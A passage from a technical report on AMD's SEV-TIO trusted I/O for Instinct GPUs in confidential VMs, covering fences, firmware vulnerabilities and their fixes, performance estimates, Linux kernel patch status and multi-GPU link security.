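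The guest cannot use its messages to the firmware to check for a fence. It can ask whether the TDI is still bound, but it needs the operator's help to find out why the registers have stopped responding. Operators can cause a fence by accident if host software moves or reclaims a page of the VM's memory while the GPU is using it, because the GPU's next access to that page can fault. Host software should therefore keep all of the VM's memory in place while a trusted GPU is bound.

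To clear a fence, the operator unbinds the TDIs and issues TIO_ASID_FENCE_CLEAR. According to AMD's overview, only TDIs on the affected root complex need to be unbound, but according to the command's description, the firmware returns IN_USE if any TDI is still bound to the guest, so it is safer to unbind them all. On a server with eight GPUs, one bad page could interrupt a job on all eight. After the operator binds the GPUs again, the guest has to verify each one, validate its registers and write its SDTE as if it were new. Shutting down the VM and removing its record with SNP_DECOMMISSION also clears the fence.

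### Unbinding and erasing the guest's data

The operator takes a GPU back with TIO_TDI_UNBIND. In an ordinary unbind, the firmware checks that the register pages are in the Pre-Guest state, as they were before the guest accepted them. A guest that shuts down cleanly should therefore first set V to 0 and clear the Validated bits on the register pages, using the same message that sets those bits. A crashed guest can't do this, so the operator will probably need the FORCE flag.

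The purge that TDISP requires before the TDI unlocks should cover the weights, prompts and intermediate results in GPU memory, along with anything left in caches and registers. The firmware specification defines no message to confirm the purge to the guest, and the VM may no longer exist by then. The customer therefore has to trust that the GPU firmware measured earlier performs the purge correctly.

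A guest can overwrite its buffers in GPU memory before it releases the GPU. This adds little overhead and erases the largest part of the data, but the guest can't do it if the operator stops the VM without warning.

The host can also retain state from the old binding. AMD's February 2026 bulletin describes CVE-2025-29946, in which the SEV firmware did not fully flush the IOMMU. A privileged attacker could have used this to compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a guest's memory. AMD fixed it for the EPYC 9005 series in June 2025.

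### Attacks on the RMP

Every GPU access to private memory depends on the RMP being correct. In October 2025, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) published RMPocalypse, an attack that lets a malicious hypervisor corrupt the RMP.

The RMP is in ordinary memory, and once it is active it protects itself as well as the guests' pages. While the ASP is still setting it up, a separate barrier has to keep the processor cores from changing it. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes a gap in that barrier and shows that a single 8-byte write is enough to compromise the entire table. The attack read and changed a confidential VM's memory, switched on debugging and forged attestation values, and it worked every time.

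The attack was demonstrated against VMs, not trusted devices, but it would also defeat SEV-TIO. Step 6 of the GPU's read gives no protection if the attacker writes the entries. The attack happens when the operator starts SEV-SNP, before the customer's VM exists, so the guest cannot observe it.

According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affects the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series. AMD tracks it as CVE-2025-0033 and has released fixes. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists TurinPI 1.0.0.6 as the first safe version for the 9005 series. Server makers build TurinPI, a package of startup firmware, into their BIOS updates, so operators get the fix from the server maker.

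That version is no longer enough. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes another flaw, reported by Schlüter, Shinde and a colleague, that lets a privileged attacker change how the processor routes MMIO traffic. The table lists the 9005 series fixes most relevant to trusted devices.

| Flaw | What a hostile host could do | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-0029 | Selectively drop a guest's DMA writes | TurinPI 1.0.0.5 |
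| CVE-2025-48509 | Cause the system to misidentify I/O memory | TurinPI 1.0.0.5 |
| CVE-2025-0033 (RMPocalypse) | Corrupt the RMP during initialization | TurinPI 1.0.0.6 |
| CVE-2025-29946 | Exploit an incomplete flush of the IOMMU | TurinPI 1.0.0.6 |
| CVE-2025-54510 | Change the routing of MMIO traffic | TurinPI 1.0.0.8 |

A customer cannot read the BIOS version from inside a VM, but the attestation report contains security version numbers. For the routing flaw, AMD tells verifiers of 9005 machines to require an SNP value of at least 5. Because these numbers rise with each round of fixes, this minimum should also exclude machines that lack earlier fixes. For some flaws, including CVE-2025-0029 and CVE-2025-29946, AMD also lists a "mitigation bit" to check.

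This check should work even against RMPocalypse. The attacker can forge the guest's measurement but cannot hide old firmware, because the VCEK depends on the firmware versions. The server that releases the model key in the earlier example should therefore use 5 as its minimum on the 9005 series, and raise it when AMD publishes further fixes.

### How much time direct access saves

AMD wrote in 2023 that SEV-TIO has "the potential to improve I/O performance", but gave no figures. Searches of research preprints found no measurements of SEV-TIO, of the overhead of PCIe link encryption, or of any Instinct GPU with trusted I/O, though AMD or a cloud provider may have published some elsewhere. For now, any performance estimate has to use figures from other hardware.

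The most useful measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which tested eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs in a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors, with and without confidential computing. The protected setup uses NVIDIA's encrypted bounce buffer instead of TDISP, so the comparison shows roughly how much overhead direct access could remove.

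A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. Dividing that by each copy rate gives the loading time:

| Path from VM memory to one GPU | Rate | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0 x16, theoretical limit | 63 GB/s | 2.2 s |
| Direct copy without protection, measured | 51.6 GB/s | 2.7 s |
| Encrypted bounce buffer, measured with large transfers | about 10 GB/s | 14 s |
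| Encrypted bounce buffer, lower figure from the same paper | 3.5 GB/s | 40 s |

The two bounce-buffer figures differ by almost a factor of three, and Asad and Grunseid do not reconcile them where they report the figures. They give more detail about the 10 GB/s figure. In their system, about one processor core at a time does the encryption for each GPU, and a single core reaches at most 13.9 GB/s. Using more threads does not help, and with 16 threads the rate fell to 5.4 GB/s.

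SEV-TIO moves the encryption into the PCIe ports and removes the extra copy, so loading should take much closer to 2.7 seconds than to 14. It will probably take somewhat longer than 2.7 because link encryption adds data to the traffic. If the encryption used 10% of the bandwidth, for example, loading would take 3.0 seconds.

An unencrypted bounce buffer could be faster than NVIDIA's because the guest only has to copy the data, but it leaves the weights exposed, so it is not a fair alternative.

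A customer may not notice the 11-second difference. If the weights come from storage at 5 GB/s and reading overlaps with copying, loading takes at least 28 seconds on either path. Splitting the model over eight GPUs also shrinks the difference, because each GPU has its own encryption session. Each would receive 17.5 GB, which takes about 1.8 seconds at 10 GB/s and 0.3 seconds at 51.6 GB/s, if the server can sustain those rates on all eight links at once.

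Once the weights are in GPU memory, little data has to cross the link. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% for well-configured confidential inference. With unmodified serving software, however, an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost up to 39% of its throughput, falling from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, because the bounce buffer forced the GPU to wait while each new token was copied back. Patches to the serving software reduced the single-GPU loss to less than 1% in most tests, though these tests used a larger model.

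Direct access might make such patches unnecessary, because the GPU could write its results straight into private memory while it continues computing. It should also help workloads that keep moving data between the processor and the GPU, such as a server that stores parts of long conversations in main memory. Bringing 10 GB back to the GPU would take about 0.2 seconds instead of 1. Direct access would do little to reduce the 10 to 13% overhead of confidential training on eight GPUs, which Asad and Grunseid attribute entirely to encrypting traffic between the GPUs.

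## What Linux, firmware and AMD's GPU drivers support today

Released Linux kernels can connect a GPU to the SEV firmware and encrypt its PCIe link, but they can't yet assign that GPU to a confidential VM as a trusted device. AMD has the rest of the code in public development trees and, as of October 2026, was still moving it into the mainline kernel in stages. Support for trusted I/O is unconfirmed in both amdgpu, the Linux driver for AMD GPUs, and ROCm, AMD's software for running computations on them.

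### One framework, four phases

AMD, Intel, Arm and RISC-V developers share a Linux framework called PCI/TSM. It handles the steps that all their processors have in common, and each company adds a driver for its own security manager. In the cover letter to the guest patches, Kardashevskiy, in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases:

1. **Link encryption.** The host opens the SPDM session and sets up IDE. No VM takes part.
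2. **Lock and accept.** The host and guest move a TDI through the TDISP states, and the guest gets the interface report.
3. **Secure MMIO and DMA.** The host learns to map the GPU's registers and the VM's private memory for a trusted device. This changes KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and IOMMUFD, the interface through which a program such as QEMU controls the IOMMU.
4. **Device attestation.** The guest gets the GPU's certificates and measurements.

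A drawback of this order is that a kernel with the first three phases could run a GPU on private memory before Linux had a standard way to show the customer whose GPU it was.

Linux relies on firmware for the first phase, though it could carry out much of the protocol itself. Dan Williams, who maintains the framework, explains in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* that a confidential VM will later request certification of the device from the security manager. The VM doesn't trust host Linux, so keys chosen by host Linux would be useless to it. Williams adds that only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to put keys into the root port.

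### From the first patches to Linux 6.19

Kardashevskiy (2024), in *[RFC PATCH 00/21] Secure VFIO, TDISP, SEV TIO*, posted AMD's first attempt, which covered the whole path at once, as a request for comments on 23 August 2024. A second version followed in February 2025. The developers then agreed on the shared framework and split the work into phases. By October 2025 the framework's core had reached its seventh version. The announcement, archived by LWN, gave the goal for Linux 6.19 as link encryption without confidential device assignment.

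Phase 1 narrowly made that release. On 2 December 2025, Williams took over the AMD driver's last corrections from Kardashevskiy because the code had to enter linux-next, where developers test changes together, that day "to have a chance" of making the release. Linus Torvalds merged the code on 6 December, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/drivers/crypto/ccp/sev-dev-tio.c* (2025).

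The final version therefore had about four days in linux-next. Reviewers had seen earlier versions, but the short test period may help explain why AMD was still fixing clashing stream IDs in January 2026 and the order in which streams are enabled in May. Plain 6.19 may not include both fixes, so an operator with several GPUs should check that the kernel has them.

AMD was the first to get a driver into the framework. Intel's link encryption was still under review in March 2026, when Xu Yilun posted the second version of the 31-patch series.

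### What an administrator can do with a released kernel

The driver in Linux 6.19 can issue six of the SEV-TIO commands: TIO_STATUS, TIO_INIT and the four that create, connect, disconnect and reclaim a device. It has no command numbers for binding a TDI or fetching new measurements. The administrator works through files in `/sys`:

1. Check that the kernel is 6.19 or later and has the build option CONFIG_PCI_TSM. The option for AMD's Secure Processor driver selects it automatically.
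2. Read `/sys/module/ccp/parameters/tio`. The setting is on by default, and the administrator can change it only when the driver loads. A "Y" means that nobody has turned trusted I/O off. It doesn't mean that the processor supports it.
3. Look for `tsm0` in `/sys/class/tsm`. This entry represents the SEV firmware. If it is missing, the problem is on the host side.
4. Look for a directory named `tsm` under the GPU's entry in `/sys/bus/pci/devices`.
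5. Write `tsm0` to `tsm/connect`. Reading the file afterwards returns `tsm0` if the GPU is connected and nothing if it is not.
6. Read `available_secure_streams` in the directory of the PCIe host bridge above the GPU. The number should have dropped.

Step 4 is the quickest test of an Instinct GPU and is easier than decoding lspci output. According to the kernel's documentation, the directory appears only for a device that supports authentication and TDISP and that the AMD driver accepts. Once `tsm0` exists, a GPU without the directory won't get one later. The `bound` file inside the directory appears only for devices that support TDISP. Anyone with an MI350X or MI350P in an EPYC 9005 server can run this check in a minute. The result would answer a question that AMD's data sheets leave open, at least for that GPU's current firmware.

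The number in step 6 also matters on large servers because each host bridge has a limited pool of encrypted streams, and every connected GPU uses at least one. If four GPUs share a bridge with three free streams, the fourth can't connect, regardless of its firmware.

A connected device can have a file called `authenticated`, but when the `tsm` directory is present, that file only shows whether the device is connected. AMD's firmware completes a connection without validating the device's certificates, so on an AMD host an impostor device would also appear as authenticated.

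Williams compares link encryption to memory encryption, because even by itself it may protect ordinary workloads against someone who taps the PCIe bus. It doesn't protect data from the host, because a confidential VM on a released kernel still treats the GPU as untrusted and sends data through shared memory, which host software can read before the port encrypts it. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise an encrypted GPU link while having full access to the customer's model.

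A distribution kernel based on 6.19 or later should normally have phase 1 if the distribution builds the Secure Processor driver. Some distributions copy new features into older kernels, so the build option and the `tsm0` entry are better evidence than the version number.

### The guest patches

Phase 2 adds the `lock` and `accept` files inside the VM. Kardashevskiy posted it on 25 February 2026 as nine patches, with about 1,100 new lines. It probably hadn't reached the kernel by the summer. The framework's main source file, *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (Williams, 2025), shows no changes after November 2025, when it supported only the host's operations and had placeholders for the guest's. This evidence comes from one file in one test release, but Kardashevskiy (2026) also wrote in the abstract of *SEV-TIO implementation challenges*, a talk on 7 October 2026, that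 upstream development "is split in stages and continues".

The guest code needs new support from the hypervisor. An SEV-SNP guest sends requests to its hypervisor through the Guest-Hypervisor Communication Block (GHCB), a page of shared memory. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 7/9] coco/sev-guest*, adds two requests to this interface. "TIO Guest Request" carries encrypted messages between the guest and the SEV firmware, and the guest uses "TIO Op" to ask the hypervisor to bind, start or stop the GPU. The hypervisor uses a feature flag to indicate that it supports these requests.

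A hostile hypervisor can leave that flag off. The guest then never offers `lock` and `accept`, and the GPU looks like any other passed-through card. If amdgpu works through shared memory, it would load as usual and the application would run with the weights exposed, possibly without an error message. A startup script that loads weights as soon as it finds a GPU would therefore expose them. This is another reason to keep the model key on an outside server that releases it only after checking the GPU's evidence.

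With AMD's patches, the steps inside the VM are these:

1. Detach amdgpu from the GPU, or keep it from loading at boot.
2. Write `tsm0` to the GPU's `tsm/lock` file.
3. Check the evidence, which for now means using the customer's own code.
4. Write `1` to `tsm/accept`.
5. Load amdgpu.

Arm's guest patches, in *[RFC PATCH v4 00/11] coco/TSM*, use the same files in the same order, so scripts written for one processor should work on the other with few changes.

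The driver loads last because Linux determines how to handle a device's memory when the driver sets up its transfers. In an encrypted guest, Linux makes all ordinary devices use the SWIOTLB bounce buffer. Three of the nine patches remove this requirement for accepted devices, and Kardashevskiy expects DMA to private memory to "work right away" once the driver loads.

### What the reviewers objected to

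One objection was to the form of the patches. Borislav Petkov, a maintainer of the kernel's x86 code, asked Kardashevskiy to split up the main guest patch. Kardashevskiy replied that smaller pieces would be useless by themselves and harder to follow. Petkov answered the next day that usefulness doesn't matter, and that a patch should do one logical thing so that a reviewer can see whether it is reasonably free of bugs. Splitting the patch takes time but doesn't require changing the design.

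The argument about DMA was more substantial. A trusted GPU sometimes needs shared memory as well as private memory. For example, an ordinary network card can write the encrypted data it receives only to a shared buffer, and it would be convenient if the GPU could read that buffer directly. The TDISP standard allows this, but Williams told Kardashevskiy that Linux's DMA code was not ready for it and that he expected a device to lose its shared mappings when it became trusted. Jason Gunthorpe, another kernel developer, thought it was very important for the device to keep access to them.

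AMD's hardware makes this harder than Arm's. Arm has separate address spaces for private and shared memory, whereas AMD marks each access as one or the other. Without guest page tables in the IOMMU, AMD's code applied one setting to the whole device. Gunthorpe wrote in a March reply to Kardashevskiy that this effectively limited a running TDI to private memory. He suggested using vTOM, the address that divides private accesses from shared ones.

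By the end of April, Kardashevskiy had this working in a development tree, with what he called "some little hacks". The tree maps the guest's memory twice in the host's IOMMU, once starting at address zero and once starting at vTOM. With vTOM at 1 TB, the GPU uses address 32 GB to reach a private page at guest address 32 GB, and 1 TB plus 40 GB to reach a shared page at guest address 40 GB. The driver doesn't have to add the offset itself if Linux's DMA code gives it the right address.

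A third problem, present since the first version, involves the PCIe command register, which has one bit that lets a device start transfers and another that turns on its memory ranges. In 2024, Kardashevskiy noted that both bits must stay set once the guest has validated the GPU's registers, but that Linux clears them at certain points during boot. The February 2026 series still included a patch for this, marked as a request for comments. GPU drivers also write to this register when they unload or suspend, so testers should try unloading and reloading amdgpu before they depend on it. The 2024 to-do list also included PCI resets and power states. Both matter for GPUs, since a driver usually resets a GPU that hangs.

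### The host side: IOMMUFD, KVM and QEMU

Most of the unfinished work is in Phase 3. When a guest requests an operation on its GPU, the request goes from the VM to KVM, then to QEMU, which runs the VM and emulates its hardware, then to IOMMUFD, and finally to the AMD driver that communicates with the SEV firmware. Linux 6.19 has only skeleton functions for the last part of this path, and no interface through which QEMU could call them.

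Kumar K.V (2026), in *[PATCH v5 0/5] Add iommufd ioctls to support TSM operations*, proposes that interface, which lets QEMU bind and unbind a device and pass on the guest's requests. The fifth version appeared on 25 May 2026, and Souradeep Chakrabarti was still commenting on it on 13 July.

The developers disagreed about how to classify the requests. Kardashevskiy needed to cover three kinds: binding a TDI, starting it, and opening its registers and DMA, the last of which changes no TDISP state. The draft gave each request a "scope" meant to limit what it could do. Williams concluded that the scope had no role in security and leaned towards labelling requests by processor architecture instead. In June, Kardashevskiy objected that the kernel already has this information, so there was no point in checking the architecture then.

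Once Linux releases an interface like this, it normally has to support it indefinitely, so the developers want to settle it first. QEMU can't sensibly adopt the interface until they do.

IOMMUFD also needs a new way to map private memory. QEMU normally maps the guest's memory into its own address space and gives IOMMUFD a pointer to it. KVM keeps private memory in an object called guest_memfd, which deliberately prevents this mapping, so QEMU has no pointer to give. Kardashevskiy's *[RFC PATCH kernel] iommufd* proposes that QEMU instead specify the guest_memfd object and an offset within it. QEMU would also have to update the IOMMU whenever the guest changes a page between private and shared. If it missed an update, the GPU's next access to that page could fault, and a fault can trigger the ASID fence that cuts off the VM's other trusted devices.

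AMD keeps a separate QEMU tree, and the 2024 version added an `x-tio` option to its PCI device assignment code. The "x-" prefix marks the option as experimental. It is unconfirmed whether mainline QEMU has merged any of this work. Mainline QEMU could not support the whole path on a released kernel without the IOMMUFD interface.

QEMU also has to change how it divides the GPU's register space. It normally emulates the table that directs a device's interrupts, so it cuts that table out of the device's memory range and gives the guest the rest. For trusted assignment, the ranges must match those in the GPU's interface report. In May 2026, Kardashevskiy was considering either making QEMU read the reports or hoping that makers of trusted devices align the table to a 4 KB page, which would avoid the problem. Gunthorpe described a related plan to take the GPU's whole MMIO space away from QEMU and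 remove it from the host kernel's mappings, which would keep a stray access from crashing the host.

Trying the whole path today requires AMD's code for the host kernel, the guest kernel and QEMU. Kardashevskiy's letter points to the `tsm` branch of AMD's linux-kvm repository for the host and `tsm-staging` for the guest. I would treat this setup as experimental, because the interfaces between the three parts are still changing and Linux distributions and cloud providers are unlikely to support the combination.

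### Attestation is still being designed

The fourth phase has taken the longest to get started. In the conference session *PCI device authentication & encryption*, Kardashevskiy and Poirier set out to revive the previous year's discussion. They asked whether developers still agreed on using netlink, a Linux channel for messages between the kernel and ordinary programs, to deliver a device's evidence. They also asked whether to design the process around PCI/TSM first, without waiting for Linux's separate project to authenticate PCIe devices by itself.

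The netlink plan was still under discussion in June 2026. In the exchange with Kardashevskiy, Williams described an interface that stores certificates, measurements and reports on the host, so the host can answer a guest's request for them without forwarding it to the firmware. Kardashevskiy agreed with that part. The guest still has to compare the digests, because the copies come from host software.

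### Firmware

The feature bit that Linux reads at startup is still the best sign that an EPYC 9005 machine's SEV firmware supports trusted I/O. The newest specification that AMD is known to have published is still the 0.91 preview, and the February guest patches link to the same document number. AMD may have given partners a later revision, but this is unconfirmed. A new revision could change the command layout, and operators would then have to update the kernel and firmware together.

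When the host takes a page away from a VM, the IOMMU must discard its stored address translation for that page. According to Kardashevskiy's October abstract, Linux needs "a hack" to do this on Turin, the 9005 series, but Venice, the next EPYC generation, has "a proper fix". AMD's public feature table for the two generations doesn't list the difference. This limitation isn't a reason to avoid Turin, the only generation on which much of this code can have run so far, but a buyer who can wait might prefer Venice.

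The talk also covered large pages. The Reverse Map Table can describe 2 MB of memory with one entry or split that entry into 512 entries of 4 KB. Splitting is routine when only processor cores use the memory, but it needs more care when a GPU may be reading the same 2 MB. AMD includes handling this case among the extended features that come after basic support. A VM that serves large models may have hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so its performance could depend on this feature.

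### Has anyone run an Instinct GPU this way?

Kardashevskiy doesn't name the test devices in his letters, but he mentions in the February letter that the main function of one device doesn't use private MMIO. To test private register access on it, he added a patch that lets a small utility map the registers by hand. This is a useful test of the mapping code, but it exercises much less than a GPU driver running a model would. The shared framework's regression test uses sample code from the kernel tree, so it doesn't depend on any particular product either.

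None of the 23 files changed by the February series belongs to amdgpu, and the description of the phase 1 merge lists changes to the PCI core, the Secure Processor driver and the IOMMU driver. amdgpu may still have support, because the patches aim to let an existing driver work unchanged and AMD could submit any GPU changes separately. But the patches offer no evidence that anyone has tested them with an Instinct GPU. The same uncertainty applies to AMD's GPU virtualization driver, which an operator would need in order to share one GPU among several VMs.

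A company asking AMD about support should ask whether AMD has run specific versions of amdgpu, ROCm and the GPU firmware together in an SEV-SNP guest after a successful `accept`. A general statement that ROCm supports virtual machines would not answer that question.

### Using the GPU through shared memory

The alternative is to pass an Instinct GPU to an SEV-SNP guest as an ordinary device. Linux supports this in general. Miao (2026), in *[PATCH v4] x86/pci-dma*, describes confidential VMs with several passed-through GPUs as an existing use and addresses only their speed. Whether this approach works with Instinct GPUs and ROCm is unconfirmed.

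A GPU might have more trouble than a network card. A network driver prepares a buffer, sends it and then no longer needs it, which suits a bounce buffer well. A GPU driver also keeps long-lived areas, such as command queues, that the processor and the GPU both read and write repeatedly. No copy takes place at each access, so the driver has to allocate these areas as shared memory from the start. Programs that let the GPU use an application's own memory directly are even harder to support, because that memory is private.

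The bounce buffer's size is another limit, because Linux on x86 places the buffer below the 4 GB address. Even if it filled that whole space, the guest would have to reuse it more than 30 times to load a 140 GB model, and all the VM's GPUs would share it. Miao's patch, which was in its fourth version in June 2026, would let the buffer use higher memory.

A team that wants to find out can test in two stages, with a public model and no real prompts:

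- Pass the GPU to an ordinary VM and run a ROCm job. This rules out problems that have nothing to do with confidential computing.
- Start the same VM with SEV-SNP and repeat the job. Compare the results as well as the speed, and look in the guest's kernel log for complaints that the SWIOTLB buffer is full.

Success would show only that the software runs, because host software can still read and change the shared buffer. The buffer carries both the model's data and the programs that the driver sends to the GPU. By changing those programs, host software could make the GPU compute something else or copy data elsewhere. The MI350X and MI355X data sheets describe no mode in which the GPU decrypts protected transfers itself.

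This setup can still be reasonable if the GPU handles only public data while the VM keeps its secrets on the processor.

### Status by layer

| Layer | Needed function | Status | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Firmware commands for SEV-TIO | Public preview | Revision 0.91, July 2025 |
| SEV firmware, EPYC 9005 | Carry out those commands | Public; first version with SEV-TIO not listed | 1.58.06 current in August 2026 |
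| Host kernel, phase 1 | SPDM session and link encryption | Released | Linux 6.19 |
| Guest kernel, phase 2 | Lock, accept and unlock; new GHCB requests | Patches posted; merge unconfirmed | February 2026 |
| Host kernel, phase 3 | IOMMUFD requests from QEMU | Under review | Version 5, May 2026; comments into July |
| Host kernel, phase 3 | Map private memory for the GPU | Request for comments | February 2026 |
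| Host and guest kernel | Private and shared DMA by one device | Works in AMD's development tree | April 2026 |
| Host and guest kernel, phase 4 | Deliver certificates and measurements | In design | June 2026 |
| QEMU | Assign a GPU as a trusted device | AMD's tree; mainline unconfirmed | First posted August 2024 |
| amdgpu and ROCm | Run on a GPU the guest has accepted | Unconfirmed | No version known |
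| amdgpu and ROCm | Run in an SEV-SNP guest through shared memory | Unconfirmed; exposes the data in any case | No version known |

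## Several GPUs and the MI400 series: links other than PCIe

IDE and TDISP protect the PCIe path between the processor and a GPU. Many large models need several GPUs, and on AMD's eight-GPU boards those GPUs exchange data over Infinity Fabric, which neither standard covers. The MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, also connects to the processor over Infinity Fabric instead of PCIe.

The traffic between GPUs can be as sensitive as the traffic from the host. Serving software often gives each GPU a slice of every layer, so the GPUs must combine partial results at each layer. Those results depend on the user's prompt, and someone who records them may be able to reconstruct some of the prompt. Model weights also cross these links if one GPU loads them from a file and copies them to the rest. An attacker who can change the traffic could alter the model's answers without causing an error.

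### The eight-GPU mesh

The MI355X has seven Infinity Fabric links to other GPUs, according to TechRadar's *AMD unveils puzzling new MI355X AI GPU*. Each GPU on an eight-GPU board can therefore connect directly to the other seven, using 28 links in total and no switches. AMD's white paper on the newer CDNA 5 architecture lists the speed of each MI355X link as 153 GB/s, for a total of 1.07 TB/s per GPU. MI300X boards use the same layout.

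AMD lists Infinity Fabric Link security in its data sheets for the MI350X and MI355X, which suggests that these modules can encrypt the mesh. But AMD does not name a cipher there or explain who sets the keys, whether encryption is on by default, or how a guest could check it.

It is unconfirmed whether the mesh is encrypted and authenticated on the MI300X and MI325X. AMD's firmware notes do not settle this, because they could easily omit a link feature that the GPUs had from the start.

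Encrypting the links would stop someone with a probe on the board, but host software could try an easier attack through another GPU, because GPUs on the mesh can read and write each other's memory. If a confidential VM is assigned one GPU and the operator controls a neighbouring one, the operator can program the neighbour to request the VM's data. The neighbour is a legitimate endpoint of the link, so it would receive the data decrypted.

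The processor cannot block this attack, because the IOMMU and the Reverse Map Table (RMP) check only accesses that pass through the processor. The VM's own GPU has to reject the request. TDISP requires a device to isolate the guest's data from the operator's driver, so a compliant GPU should reject it, but this is inferred from the general rule. A buyer should ask AMD whether a locked Instinct GPU rejects requests from GPUs outside the VM, and which measurement or setting proves it.

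### One GPU, all eight, or a partition

A provider can give a confidential VM one whole GPU, all eight on the board, or a partition of one GPU. The table's entries are inferred from the design, not from tests, on the assumption that SEV-TIO already works on the PCIe link.

| The VM gets | Exposure to other tenants | Exposure to host software | Exposure to physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole GPU | Their GPUs share the mesh, so the VM's GPU must refuse their requests | The operator can send requests from any neighbouring GPU it controls | The model sends nothing over the mesh; IDE covers the PCIe link |
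| All eight GPUs | None on the mesh | The operator's software may configure the mesh, so the VM needs proof that its GPUs are connected only to each other | Partial results cross 28 links, readable if the links are unencrypted |
| A partition | Other tenants share the chip and its firmware | The operator's driver creates and manages the partitions | Same as one whole GPU |

One whole GPU is the simplest choice if the model fits. The 140 GB model in the earlier loading example would take about half of an MI355X's 288 GB of memory and leave the rest for conversations in progress. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes about 1 TB and needs at least four of these GPUs.

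Even if four GPUs would be enough for a model of that size, taking all eight leaves none for other tenants. With only four, the VM's GPUs would still be linked to four GPUs that belong to someone else. The customer also has to verify all eight, because a single fake GPU would receive partial results from the other seven.

A partition suits small models, since each one gets only 36 GB when an MI355X is split eight ways. Tenants sharing the GPU depend on its firmware to isolate them from each other, and they may still infer something about each other from timing.

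If the mesh is unencrypted, the GPUs could exchange data through the VM's private memory instead. One GPU would write its results there over PCIe and another would read them, with IDE protecting both transfers. This route does not need direct PCIe transfers between trusted devices, which revision 0.91 of AMD's firmware specification forbids.

Sending traffic between GPUs over PCIe instead of the mesh links reduces bandwidth by an amount that depends on the number of GPUs. A single mesh link carries about 77 GB/s in each direction, against a theoretical 63 GB/s for PCIe, so two GPUs would lose less than a fifth of their peak bandwidth, though latency would be higher. A GPU in a group of eight can use all seven links at once, for about 535 GB/s in each direction, and PCIe would provide roughly an eighth of that. Whether ROCm supports this route in a confidential VM is unconfirmed.

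### What AMD announced for the MI455X

AMD's documents for the older models do not mention Trusted I/O, but AMD writes in the CDNA 5 white paper that the MI455X "supports a trusted execution environment (TEE) with Trusted I/O", which is meant "to assure the confidentiality and integrity of data in the system". AMD also lists a "silicon root of trust on MI455X GPU SOC" with support for SPDM.

This is AMD's clearest commitment so far to trusted I/O on an Instinct GPU. It describes what the silicon supports but does not mention TDISP or say which software version enables the feature. AMD presents SPDM as a way to assure the supply chain and keep out untrusted firmware, but does not describe how a VM would obtain the GPU's attestation evidence.

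AMD is more specific about the links between GPUs. Each GPU's network interface contains a cryptographic unit that can optionally secure traffic with AES-256-GCM. When a VM uses several GPUs, AMD says the VM's security domain extends transparently to secure communication between them. AMD also says the guest does not have to trust the host's operating system.

Because the encryption is optional, someone has to turn it on. If the operator does this, the guest needs evidence that it was turned on. AMD does not describe such evidence.

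Other AMD material makes broader claims with less detail. AMD (2026) promises secure boot and encrypted GPU-to-GPU links for the whole MI400 series in its launch statement. A July flyer from AMD (2026) lists device identity based on DICE, runtime attestation, memory encryption and "universal link encryption" for racks of MI455X GPUs. Read literally, "universal" would include the link to the processor, but the flyer does not specify which links are encrypted.

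*AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly* (Peddie, 2026) lists the same features as AMD (the root of trust, SPDM and trusted I/O) but reports no tests of them.

### The new link between processor and GPU

The MI455X connects to its processor through a 16-lane Infinity Fabric link that carries 256 GB/s, counting both directions. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026) describes the link as a dedicated replacement for PCIe. AMD designed the GPU to work with EPYC 9006 processors, which have the matching interface.

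The link is also coherent, meaning the hardware keeps cached copies of data consistent on both sides. A processor core can therefore cache GPU memory much as it caches main memory.

ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* calls this the first time AMD has connected a separate Instinct GPU to a processor in this way, although AMD explains in a post on the MI430X that the MI250X in the Frontier supercomputer also has a coherent Infinity Fabric connection to its processor. Using this kind of link for a confidential VM is untested.

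How much of SEV-TIO still applies after the change of link depends on whether the GPU still appears to software as a PCIe device. Two pieces of evidence suggest that it does. AMD lists support for SR-IOV, a PCIe feature, and labels a GPU partition as a "virtual function" in a diagram. ServeTheHome describes the link as "effectively functioning as a dedicated PCIe Gen6 connection" with coherency added. If both sources are right, the electrical link and its packets have changed, but the GPU still has a configuration space and a requester ID.

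On that assumption, the parts of SEV-TIO would fare as follows. The middle column is inference throughout.

| Part of SEV-TIO | On the Infinity Fabric link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM session | Should carry over | SPDM works over many kinds of link, and AMD lists support for it |
| TDISP states | Probably carry over | The commands travel inside the SPDM session, and the states apply to PCIe functions |
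| IDE encryption | Needs an equivalent | IDE encrypts PCIe packets between two PCIe ports |
| Marker for trusted packets | Needs an equivalent | The T-bit is part of the PCIe packet format |
| Secure Device Table Entry (SDTE) | Probably carries over | The IOMMU can use it if requests still carry a requester ID |
| RMP check on the GPU's accesses | Should carry over | The processor makes this check after the request arrives |
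| Validation of the GPU's address ranges | May need changes | Processor cores can now cache GPU memory |

The missing IDE link leaves a gap in protection and also creates a practical obstacle. TIO_DEV_CONNECT requires IDE support, so firmware that follows revision 0.91 could not connect an MI455X unless the new link appears as an IDE link or AMD has changed the command.

AMD's rack design removes some of the threats that IDE is meant to address. The processor has its own link to each GPU inside a single tray, with no PCIe switch between them and no other card on the same bus. A technician could still attach a probe to the link, but the processor's memory modules are in the same tray, and SEV-SNP already leaves such attacks on them out of scope.

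On PCIe, link encryption also ties the traffic to the device that proved its identity over SPDM, which is necessary even when the cable is short. Without keys, a device in the middle could relay the SPDM messages to a real GPU, let the checks succeed, and then read or change the data. The new link therefore needs either its own keys or some other hardware guarantee of what is at the far end.

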